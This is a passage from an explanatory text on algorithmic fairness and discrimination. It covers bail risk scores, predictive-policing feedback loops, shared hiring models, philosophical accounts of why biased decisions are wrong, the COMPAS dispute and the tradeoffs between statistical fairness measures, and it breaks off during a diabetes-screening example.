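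Letting people override a system's recommendation can nevertheless create a disparity. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without money bail, but judges could override it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. One reason was that judges in whiter counties changed their practice more. Judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Checking only the scores would have missed this disparity, because it came from how judges used them.

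Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, also studied the Kentucky law, but found that judges gradually returned to their old habits and that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different trends between regions. Both studies could be right, because Albright studied the initial bail decision, while Stevenson's result concerns who was actually detained. Neither suggests that giving judges a score and leaving the decision to them will reliably make bail fairer.

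### When decisions create the next data

The examples so far have treated each decision as separate, but the result of a decision often becomes a record that influences later ones. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to work out what happens when police send patrols based on where they have recorded crime before.

Imagine two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. The police can patrol one district a day. They keep an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning they draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the district it represents. If the officers find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

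Suppose past patrols concentrated on A, so the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The police have a 60% chance of patrolling A. If a patrol has the same chance *c* of finding a crime in either district, they add a red ball with probability 0.6 × *c* and a black ball with probability 0.4 × *c*. So on average, 60% of the new records will come from A, and the data will seem to confirm that A has more crime. Collecting more data doesn't correct the mistake, because the original imbalance determines where the new data come from.

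The model can produce unequal patrols even from an unbiased start. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, an early discovery of crime in one district makes the next patrol more likely to go there. In the long run, A's share of the patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is a 50% chance that one district ends up with at least three times as many patrols as the other, although both have the same crime rate.

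Always patrolling the district with more recorded crime does more damage than choosing the district by random draw. Suppose A has 11 records and B has 10. Police patrol A on the first day, so only A can gain new records, and they never visit B. Even with random draws from the urn, almost every patrol eventually goes to A if crime is slightly more common there.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that accounts for how often the police visit each district. If 80% of patrols go to A, the police should add a ball for only 20% of the crimes they find there, and for 80% of those they find in B. New red balls then arrive at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 times the chance of finding a crime in A, and new black balls at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times the chance in B. Because the two factors are equal, the urn gradually comes to reflect how much crime each district has.

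This shows that feedback can produce a disparity, but not how often it has done so in real cities. Residents report many crimes themselves, and those reports don't depend on where the police patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that adding them weakens the loop without eliminating it. The danger should be greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a commercial prediction method on drug records from Oakland, California. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

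Evidence from real patrols has been more reassuring. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, police used an algorithm's predictions on some days and a human analyst's on others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports no significant difference in the racial composition of arrests between the two. This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. The trial can't rule out a slower feedback loop, or one that was already affecting both the algorithm and the analysts, who also worked from past crime records.

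In lending, feedback comes from missing records, because a bank can't observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid. If it wrongly believes that people from one neighbourhood won't repay, it refuses them and never discovers the mistake. In policing, a patrol that finds nothing can at least reveal a false positive, but a refused borrower has no chance to prove the bank wrong. The bank could approve a small random sample of the people its model rejects and check whether they repay. This would cost some money in defaults, but without it the bank's records can make a bad model look good for years.

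Random checks are also useful in benefit fraud investigations. If DWP separately recorded the results of the random requests that it mixes with its model's referrals, it could estimate how common fraud is among people the model wouldn't have flagged. Staff would have to judge the random cases correctly, or their mistakes would carry over into the estimate.

### Rejected by everyone at once

When many organisations use the same system, the same person can also face the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Maya, a qualified applicant, applies to ten employers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one model with the same settings, they all make the same mistake, and the chance is 30%.

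The usual measures of accuracy don't capture this difference. With 1,000 applicants like Maya, there are on average 3,000 wrongful rejections in either case. When the employers judge independently, almost everyone gets several offers, and it is very unlikely that anyone gets none. When they share a model, 700 people get ten offers each and 300 get none. An employer that carefully reviewed its own decisions would find an error rate of 30% in both cases, so it couldn't tell them apart.

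In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask why this should be wrong if no individual employer has treated the applicant unfairly. They consider a system that rejects people for arbitrary reasons, such as a quirk in the training data that has nothing to do with ability or race. They argue that an arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when it operates at a large enough scale to exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities. A single employer that chooses arbitrarily usually does little harm when other employers would choose differently, so they reject the common view that arbitrariness is wrong in itself.

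This argument extends the concern about bias to people who don't belong to any protected group. An applicant might be rejected for every job because a program misreads her unusual CV layout. Comparing rejection rates by race or sex would probably not reveal this, and she might never know what she had in common with others the program rejected. The concern also applies to people who do belong to a protected group. The man suing Workday, for example, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software without success.

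Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the idea into a measurement. They call the tendency for the same people to get bad outcomes from every system *outcome homogenization*. To measure it, they divide the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

**homogenization = observed rate of failure by all systems / product of the systems' failure rates.**

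A value of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than chance would produce. In Maya's case, the value would be 0.3/0.09, or about 3.3, for two employers using the same model, and about 50,000 for ten. Because the measure can become very large when many systems are involved, it is best to report the number of people excluded alongside it.

The researchers also tested whether sharing parts of a system is enough to cause the problem. On standard fairness datasets, models trained on the same data consistently failed the same people more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial or other groups, which supports Creel and Hellman's worry about people whom group comparisons miss. Results were mixed when developers adapted the same large general-purpose model for different tasks. The adaptation method made a significant difference, so sharing a base model doesn't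 always lead to the same failures.

Separate products can also fail the same people. In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found some inputs that every product they compared got wrong. When one company improved its product, it rarely fixed many of the cases that all its competitors also got wrong. Buying from a different vendor may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

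Human recruiters read the same CV and often have the same prejudices, though, so it would be unfair to compare shared software with ten perfectly independent employers. Suppose one qualified applicant in ten has a foreign-sounding name that makes each recruiter 90% likely to reject her, while the others face a 23% chance. The average rejection rate is still about 30%, but about 3.5% of all qualified applicants are now rejected by all ten recruiters, and almost all of them have such names. That share is thousands of times higher than if every applicant independently faced a 30% chance of rejection at each employer, even though humans made all the decisions. A shared model that ignored names could easily be an improvement for these applicants, even if it excluded some other people everywhere.

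Shared systems can also be more accurate, and examining one model thoroughly takes less work than examining ten. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any one of them used before. When one employer misses a good candidate, a competitor can usually hire her, but if they all use the same ranking, they all miss her. Each employer may still have good reason to adopt the shared algorithm, even though they would all do better with some variety.

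Using different models reduces exclusion quickly if their mistakes are independent. With two models, each used by five employers, the chance that all ten wrongly reject Maya falls from 30% to 9%, and with three models it falls to 2.7%. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions, for example by sometimes accepting people whose scores are just below the threshold. Such randomness is easier to defend in hiring, where a rejected applicant can try elsewhere and many candidates are about equally good, than in deciding whom to arrest.

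Errors are even harder to escape with the British police database, because every force in the country can search it with the same software. Moving to another city won't help someone whose face the software keeps confusing with other people's. One force might clear her after a false match without the next force knowing, especially if officers didn't record the search. Similarly, no single employer can see that an applicant has been rejected everywhere. Only someone with access to results from many users, such as the software's supplier or a regulator that can demand its records, can find these people.

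## What makes a biased decision wrong and not just mistaken?

Any program that predicts fraud will sometimes flag honest people. If it flags honest migrants twice as often as honest citizens, many people would call that discrimination, even though a program has no opinion of migrants, its designers may have meant them no harm, and the data may be accurate.

Suppose 1,000 migrants and 1,000 citizens claim a benefit. Of those who moved house in the past year, 12% are committing fraud, compared with 2% of everyone else, and these rates are the same for migrants and citizens. The benefits office flags everyone with more than a 10% chance of fraud, which means everyone who has moved. Its model doesn't use nationality, but 200 of the migrants have moved, compared with only 100 of the citizens. The office therefore wrongly flags 176 of the 960 honest migrants (18%) and 88 of the 970 honest citizens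 (9%).

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) points out that even an accurate model will usually overestimate the chance of a bad outcome for more members of a disadvantaged group, because its members more often have the characteristics associated with that outcome.

Suppose Ana, the applicant in Leeds who lost her advance, is one of the 176 honest migrants. She can complain that the office held up her rent money over a fraud she didn't commit, but so can any of the 88 honest citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a non-comparative complaint, because it concerns how the office should treat anybody. Ana may also have a comparative complaint, that the office treated her worse than other people, but this is less clear. Some legal philosophers have argued that discrimination is never a separate wrong, and that every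 apparent example violates some other right. In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau accepts that they might be correct, but points out that finding one wrong in an act doesn't rule out others.

### Harm

On the simplest account, discrimination is wrong because it does harm. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination*, a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a version of this account defended by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. His version gives extra weight to harming people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and it considers how many small setbacks can add up to lasting disadvantage for a group.

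If this is right, the office may have wronged Ana even though nobody meant to. It should do whatever reduces the harm most, such as paying part of her advance while staff check her claim. That could be enough even if the model kept flagging honest migrants twice as often.

Equalising error rates wouldn't necessarily help Ana. The office could do it by wrongly flagging another 90 honest citizens, which would harm them without benefiting her. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses this "levelling down" objection against the idea that unequal effects on groups are unjust in themselves. He also argues that justice concerns individuals, not group averages, and that a disadvantage in one area can be part of a distribution that is fair overall. On this view, the gap between 18% and 9% can help identify who is suffering, but it isn't wrong in itself.

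The main difficulty for the harm account is that some discrimination seems wrong although it is harmless. Sangiuliano describes an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She never learns why, and she soon finds a better-paid job. A defender of the account can reply that the employer has a bad character but did nothing impermissible, or that he broke a rule against discrimination that prevents more harm when people follow it without exceptions.

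### Respect and social meaning

Many philosophers think the employer wronged the woman by the way he made his decision. On Eidelson's account, as Sangiuliano presents it, respecting people as equals means trying to find out what their interests are and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's. People can fail to do this without hostility. The benefits office's managers failed if they never considered how the model would affect migrants, or if they saw the 18% and didn't mind because the people were foreign. Eidelson also objects to decisions that don't respect a person's autonomy. This is one way to understand the complaint that Ana wasn't treated as an individual, since the model's assessment of her was based on what other people who had moved did.

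The managers therefore commit the wrong. They would not have disrespected Ana if they had investigated the gap, looked for alternatives and kept the model for good reasons, even though she would have lost the same amount of money. Some philosophers object that motives determine how much we should blame someone, not whether the act was permissible. For example, a man who saves a drowning swimmer in hope of a reward still acts permissibly.

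Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, looks instead at what a decision expresses. She argues that treating people differently because of a trait is wrong when it demeans them. In her view, whether it demeans them depends on the trait's history and the decision-maker's power, not on anyone's intentions or whether the victim feels insulted. The Dutch tax authority's use of citizenship as a risk factor is a plausible example, because it implied that foreigners were less trustworthy.

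Ana's case is harder for this account, because the model uses only her change of address and she never sees the score. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, considers explicit classification by race or sex more likely to demean people than a neutral rule with unequal effects. If the model did use nationality, removing it might end the insult without changing the error rates. Critics also doubt that a demeaning meaning matters by itself. Sangiuliano describes a tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist couldn't have known better, it is unclear what there is to condemn.

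### Equal standing

Moreau thinks that no single feature explains every case. On her theory, discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, and it can do so in three ways. All three could apply to Ana:

- *Subordination* gives a group lower standing in society, partly through practices that look neutral but suit the dominant group. Asking for a tenancy agreement suits people with formal leases, but Ana rents a room from a friend's cousin.
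- *Loss of deliberative freedom* means having to treat a trait as a possible cost in every decision. A migrant who knows that the office distrusts people who move may stay in a bad room, or not claim at all.
- *Denial of basic goods* deprives people of what they need to live as equals and for others to see them that way. Money for rent is a likely example.

The office could address much of this by accepting other evidence of rent, such as bank transfers, and telling applicants what it checks. Critics reply that two of Moreau's wrongs may reduce to subordination, because people have to consider a trait in every decision only if society often treats those who have it badly. Someone would still have to explain why subordination is wrong, and that explanation would again appeal to harm or disrespect.

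Moreau regards unintended discrimination as a form of negligence. She considers employers who use a promotion test that fewer Black and Hispanic candidates pass, although a fairer test would work almost as well. One employer knows about the better test but doesn't bother to adopt it. Another suspects that there is one and avoids finding out. A third has never wondered whether minority candidates find the test harder. Moreau blames all three, because looking into the problem would have taken little effort compared with what the candidates lost. Some would object that private employers shouldn't have to bear the burden of a problem that society created. She answers that the burden would otherwise fall on the people they exclude.

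### When an earlier injustice explains the data

Hellman has also proposed a different explanation, that people have a moral reason not to *compound* an injustice. This explanation applies even when a model is perfectly accurate and insults nobody. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) traces the idea to a 1969 case in which an American court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

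Hellman's main example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die during the policy, so the price is accurate. But the insurer uses the abuse as its reason for charging her more, which adds a financial loss to what she has already suffered. Hellman thinks a decision can also compound an injustice by relying on its direct effects, as when an employer rejects someone for lacking skills that her underfunded school never taught her.

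Whether the benefits office compounds an injustice therefore depends on why the migrants move so often. If landlords illegally refuse to give them long leases, the office is holding the effects of that discrimination against them. If they move because they have only just arrived in the country, it probably isn't. The data are already accurate, so better data won't solve the problem. The office would have to ignore the change of address or give it less weight, and check that other inputs don't reintroduce the same injustice. Hellman thinks people should act on the best evidence they have, so the office doesn't need to be certain about the cause. The reason to avoid compounding injustice can also be outweighed, and she admits that it may change decisions only in borderline cases.

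Eidelson doubts that this is a distinct wrong. He imagines a prison authority that refuses early release to people whose personality tests indicate a risk of violence. One prisoner has such a personality because he suffered abuse as a child. The authority cares only about violence, and the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the authority owes this prisoner the same as it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and no more to blame for it. Hellman has replied that their intuitions may simply differ.

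Eidelson's objection seems right about Ana. It is hard to see why she should receive her advance if a prejudiced landlord made her move, but not if a flood did. Still, the landlord's prejudice would be a good reason to act against landlords, and finding out about it could help the office predict how its model will affect migrants.

Eidelson's own explanation concerns future effects rather than history. When disadvantage follows a visible line such as race, people use the trait to guess who is qualified or honest. Those who expect rejection then have less reason to invest in their skills, which can make the guess true. Their friends and relatives are often disadvantaged too, so they can't help much. Eidelson calls the result *patterned inequality* and thinks it would be just as bad if it had arisen innocently. Accurate predictions tend to reinforce it. For example, if Ana can't pay her rent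 and has to move again, her next application will look riskier. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) discusses this pattern alongside the related problem of the same people repeatedly losing out, as when many employers share a model.

This explains why society should care about the gap, but it gives Ana no special complaint of her own. Her loss matters because it adds to the pattern, and an equally poor citizen might lose as much without adding to one.

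### Do only the effects matter?

Consequentialists think that an act is right if it leads to the best outcome. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020), by the computer scientists Dallas Card and Noah Smith, applies this view to machine learning. The consequentialist calculation weighs outcomes by their probability, like the threshold formula, but it includes every consequence, not just the harms of false positives and false negatives. It doesn't refer to fairness, so a gap between migrants and citizens matters only if it makes the outcome worse.

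Card and Smith use this to criticise the usual statistical tests of fairness. These tests count only the people about whom the model makes decisions, not their families or neighbours. They also measure only the immediate result, and anyone who relies on them assumes that one statistic captures everything that matters morally. A loan can pay for an education or lead to bankruptcy, but a test that compares approval rates counts both as successes. To judge the benefits model, a consequentialist would want to know what happened to the families it flagged, what the office did with the money it saved, and what any alternative would have done.

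The main difficulty is deciding how to value an outcome. The most common approach is to add up everyone's wellbeing, but nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's, and the total doesn't show who loses. Taking ten units of wellbeing from each of 100 migrants counts the same as taking one unit from each of 1,000 people. Consequentialists can give more weight to the worst-off, but the weights are open to dispute, and Card and Smith conclude that choosing them is a political act. An office could therefore justify almost any model by choosing convenient values, unless it had to state them publicly.

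### If the pattern is accurate, why not use it?

Statistical discrimination means using a group trait to predict something else, such as using age to predict car accidents. Its defenders say that ignoring accurate information is irrational, and that restricting its use can hurt the people the restriction is supposed to protect.

The benefits example supports them up to a point. The model catches 36 cheats and wrongly stops 264 honest people, of whom 176 are migrants. To catch as many cheats through random checks, the office would have to check about 1,030 of the 2,000 applicants, and it would wrongly stop about 990 honest people, including about 490 migrants. Honest migrants are much less likely to be wrongly stopped with the model than with random checks, even though the model treats them worse than citizens. Eidelson gives a similar warning about mortgages. If a bank lends to more Black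 applicants by relaxing its criteria, and many of them lose their homes, the change may leave the group worse off.

However, this is a reason to use a change of address, not nationality. Flagging every migrant would be a poor way to find fraud, since only 4% of them are cheating, and nationality would add nothing once the office knew who had moved. A group trait is often just a substitute for information that the decision-maker could get with a little more effort.

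Critics object to using even an informative trait when past injustice made it informative. In 1971 the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates. Men there probably did have more business experience on average, but only because generations of women had been steered away from business. Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes that courts should presume against using sex as a predictor whenever past injustice is likely to be what makes it predictive. Eidelson would add that such a law helps to keep the generalisation true, because women who can't get the work can't gain the experience. An organisation that looks only at this year's accuracy will miss that harm, which falls mostly on people outside the organisation.

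The defence is therefore a good argument against a proposal to stop predicting, but the office has other options. For example, it could use the model to decide whose papers to check and still pay everyone on time. An accurate prediction that Ana has a 12% chance of cheating doesn't justify making her wait for her rent money.

### What a deployer owes

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain ordinary prejudice. He considers the prospects for a single explanation "bleak". A deployer can act without one, because each account gives some reason to examine the model.

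Reducing harm requires finding out who suffers it, so a consequentialist would examine the model whenever the likely benefit exceeded the cost, as it usually will when people could lose their homes. Eidelson's idea of respect explicitly includes an effort to learn about people's interests, and Moreau's negligent employers are at fault partly because they didn't look. Hellman's concern about demeaning treatment supports a narrower duty to review the inputs and how staff treat applicants. Her concern about compounding injustice adds a duty to ask why an input predicts fraud. Comparing error rates would answer only some of these questions.

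The accounts lead to different conclusions when a system treats people unequally without harming them. Suppose the office's software puts a warning symbol beside every foreign applicant's name, but staff ignore it and everyone gets paid the same day. Error rates would not reveal a problem. If the symbol has no effect, the harm account gives little reason to object, while Hellman could still say that it demeans the applicants. Removing the symbol would take almost no effort, so the office should probably remove it even if it is unsure which account is right.

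The choice is harder when a system is beneficial but unequal. Suppose that before the office had a model, its staff wrongly stopped 30% of honest migrants and 25% of honest citizens. With the model, the figures are 18% and 9%. Both groups are better off, but honest migrants used to be 1.2 times as likely as honest citizens to be stopped and are now twice as likely. Someone worried about patterned inequality might think the model has made things worse, and Moreau would expect the office to look for a version that does more for migrants. But if no such version exists yet, going back to the old method would mean wrongly stopping another 112 honest migrants to get a smaller ratio, and the office would probably struggle to explain that to them.

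## Which measure of fairness fits which use?

A benefits office that wants to compare its treatment of migrants and citizens first has to choose a measure. DWP's model looks unfair to non-UK nationals if judged by how often it flagged each group, but fair if judged by how often staff then refused the flagged requests. Neither comparison directly measures how often the model flags honest people in each group, which is probably what Ana would most like to know.

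*Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (Russell, 2020) reports that one survey found more than twenty statistical definitions of fairness. Most disputes involve only a few of them. In the formulas below, Y is 1 for people who have the predicted trait and 0 for everyone else, S is a person's score, t is the threshold, and a and b are two groups. P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) is the probability that someone in group a with a score of s has the trait.

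- *Equal selection rates* means that the system flags the same share of each group: P(S > t | a) = P(S > t | b).
- *Error-rate parity* means that the system wrongly flags the same share of the people who lack the trait in each group, P(S > t | Y = 0, a) = P(S > t | Y = 0, b), and misses the same share of those who have it, P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, a) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, b). Some people demand only one of these equalities.
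- *Calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of having the trait in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) for every score s.

*Predictive parity* is similar to calibration but coarser, and means that a flag is equally reliable in each group: P(Y = 1 | S > t, a) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, b). A calibrated score can fail this test. If everyone flagged in group a has a score of 60% and everyone flagged in group b has a score of 90%, both scores may be calibrated, but flags are right more often in group b.

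### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over these measures began with COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the people assessed before trial and looked up their later criminal records. It counted a defendant as reoffending if police booked them into jail for a new crime within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 and above as higher-risk.

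| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Rated higher-risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Rated higher-risk, of those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low-risk, of those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, of those rated higher-risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

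ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Besides the gap in false positives, it pointed out that among defendants who reoffended, white people were much more likely than Black people to have been rated low-risk. Even with the cutoff raised to 8, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The company relied on the last row of the table, where a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers checked each score from 1 to 10 and found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated by race. Both sides were right about the numbers, but ProPublica divided the mistaken ratings by the number of people who didn't reoffend, while Northpointe divided them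 by the number of people rated higher-risk.

ProPublica mistakenly kept defendants without two full years of records if they had reoffended but dropped them if they hadn't, so its data contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this reduced the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also affects the 63% and 59% that Northpointe relied on. It barely changes the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people who didn't reoffend, so the gap in those rates that started the dispute remains.

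### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a better program usually couldn't have satisfied both sides. The proof uses a formula that connects the false positive rate (FPR) to three other quantities: the base rate (*p*), the share of true cases that the system flags (TPR), and the share of flagged people who are true cases (PPV).

In a group of N people, *p* × N are true cases, and the system correctly flags TPR × *p* × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. If PPV is 0.7, for example, there are three false flags for every seven correct ones. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × *p* × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*) × N people who lack the trait gives

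**FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.**

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a system has a TPR and a PPV of 0.7 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
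| People without the trait | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The system catches the same share of true cases in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, because group A has more false flags and fewer innocent people. The system could reduce group A's false positive rate to 7.5% without making its flags less reliable, but only by catching 17.5% of the true cases in that group instead of 70%.

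The formula also helps explain the size of the COMPAS gap. On ProPublica's figures, *p*/(1 − *p*) was about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants as for white ones. Even if COMPAS had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its ratings had been equally reliable, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the cutoff caught 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

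*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. The first condition is a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% have the trait, and so on for every other score. The second is that people with the trait have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people without it. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

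To prove this, suppose that in both groups the average score is *x* for people with the trait and *y* for people without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*. Unless *x* is 1, this can be rearranged as *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If *x* is 1, then *y* must be 0, and the predictions are perfect.

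Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can approximately meet all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on a computer producing the scores, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition has the same problem. The theorems show that certain statistics can't all be equal across groups. Deciding whether fairness requires any of them to be equal takes a moral argument, so the theorems alone don't establish that fairness is impossible.

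### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates between groups aren't unfair in themselves. He imagines randomly giving each person a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then randomly assigning each person to one of two rooms. A program reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. No other method could do as well, and the program ignores which room a person is in. Its error rates can still differ between the rooms because their coins may have different chances of landing heads.

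In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, 10 people in each room get heads. But the program wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people who get tails in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for 1 of the 10 people who get heads in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B. Its predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B.

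Hedden considers eleven statistical measures of fairness, and this program fails all except calibration. The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the failures. The program fails because Room A's coins are easier to predict, as the younger patients were in the earlier hospital example. Since the program treats nobody unfairly, Hedden concludes that fairness can't require meeting the other ten measures, though he accepts that failing one may be evidence that something else is wrong.

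Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a risk score depends on other people's records. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so a program has to rely on what similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues think people have some right to be treated as individuals, so predictions based on other people may have to meet further conditions, possibly including error-rate parity.

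This reply isn't very convincing. Hedden also imagines sending real people to the rooms at random, with scores based on ordinary features such as those that predict loan defaults. The error rates could still differ between the rooms, and it would be strange to complain about that. It is also unclear how error-rate parity would make a program treat a defendant as an individual. If the program judges him by what other people did, it still does so when its error rate is the same for another group.

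A better objection is that belonging to a disadvantaged group can make people poorer or more heavily policed, whereas being in room A does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate describes several arguments that start from this difference. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood has trouble proving it. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others. On their view, an error gap is a reason to look for a better model rather than to make the existing one worse for the group it serves well.

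Long (2020), in *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, uses a caving trip to illustrate a problem with equalising error rates. The organisers want to exclude anyone over six feet tall, because the caves would be dangerous for them. They don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone whose stride is above a certain length. Stride length predicts height equally well for men and women. More men than women are tall, so the organisers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 shorter men (50%) and 20 of the 100 shorter women (20%). To equalise these false positive rates using strides alone, they would have to exclude some women while accepting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

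Long thinks a fair procedure gives proper weight to each person's interests when it sets the threshold. If a mistake harms members of one group more, that can justify a different threshold for them, as it might for Ana. The false positive rates don't justify one. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give money to everyone at high risk of reoffending. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making the money harder for them to get.

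Hellman takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that predictive parity concerns what someone should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. She would compare the balance of false positives and false negatives in each group. COMPAS wrongly rated 805 Black defendants higher-risk and 532 low-risk, compared with 349 and 461 white defendants. Its mistakes were therefore more often too harsh for Black defendants and too lenient for white ones. This difference could mean that someone cared less about wrongly jailing Black people. It could also result from applying one threshold to groups with different base rates, so Hellman treats it as a reason for suspicion, not proof.

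### How much does calibration guarantee?

Calibration is the only measure that Hedden's example doesn't rule out, but the usual argument for it, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, is weaker than it sounds. Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) that this claim is mistaken, because each person belongs to many groups and a score that is calibrated for some of them usually isn't for others. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men it rated high-risk reoffended, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who trusted the rating because it meant the same for Black and white defendants would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

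Philosophers also disagree about whether a lack of calibration is always unfair. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that people don't usually assume this in ordinary hiring, and says there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that a lack of calibration is unfair only in some cases, so a persuasive example from one use proves little about another.

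A calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. The researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have warned that a lender could do this by ignoring useful information. Suppose 90% of applicants in a city's north would repay a loan and 70% in the south would, whatever their race. If a bank scores each applicant at their district's average, its scores are calibrated by race. With a threshold of 80%, it refuses everyone in the south. But by checking incomes, it could have found that 60% of southern applicants had a 90% chance of repaying, while the rest had a 40% chance. If most Black applicants live in the south, the bank has excluded many reliable Black borrowers even though its scores are calibrated.

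### When parity harms the people it should protect

Corbett-Davies, Goel and their collaborators have also argued that strict rules about equality can hurt disadvantaged groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with diabetes screening. Diabetes is easier to manage if doctors find it early, but screening takes patients' time and money, so it is worthwhile only for people whose risk is high enough. Earlier research put this threshold at about 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the diabetes risk of 18,000 American adults from a national health survey, then tried three popular fairness rules.

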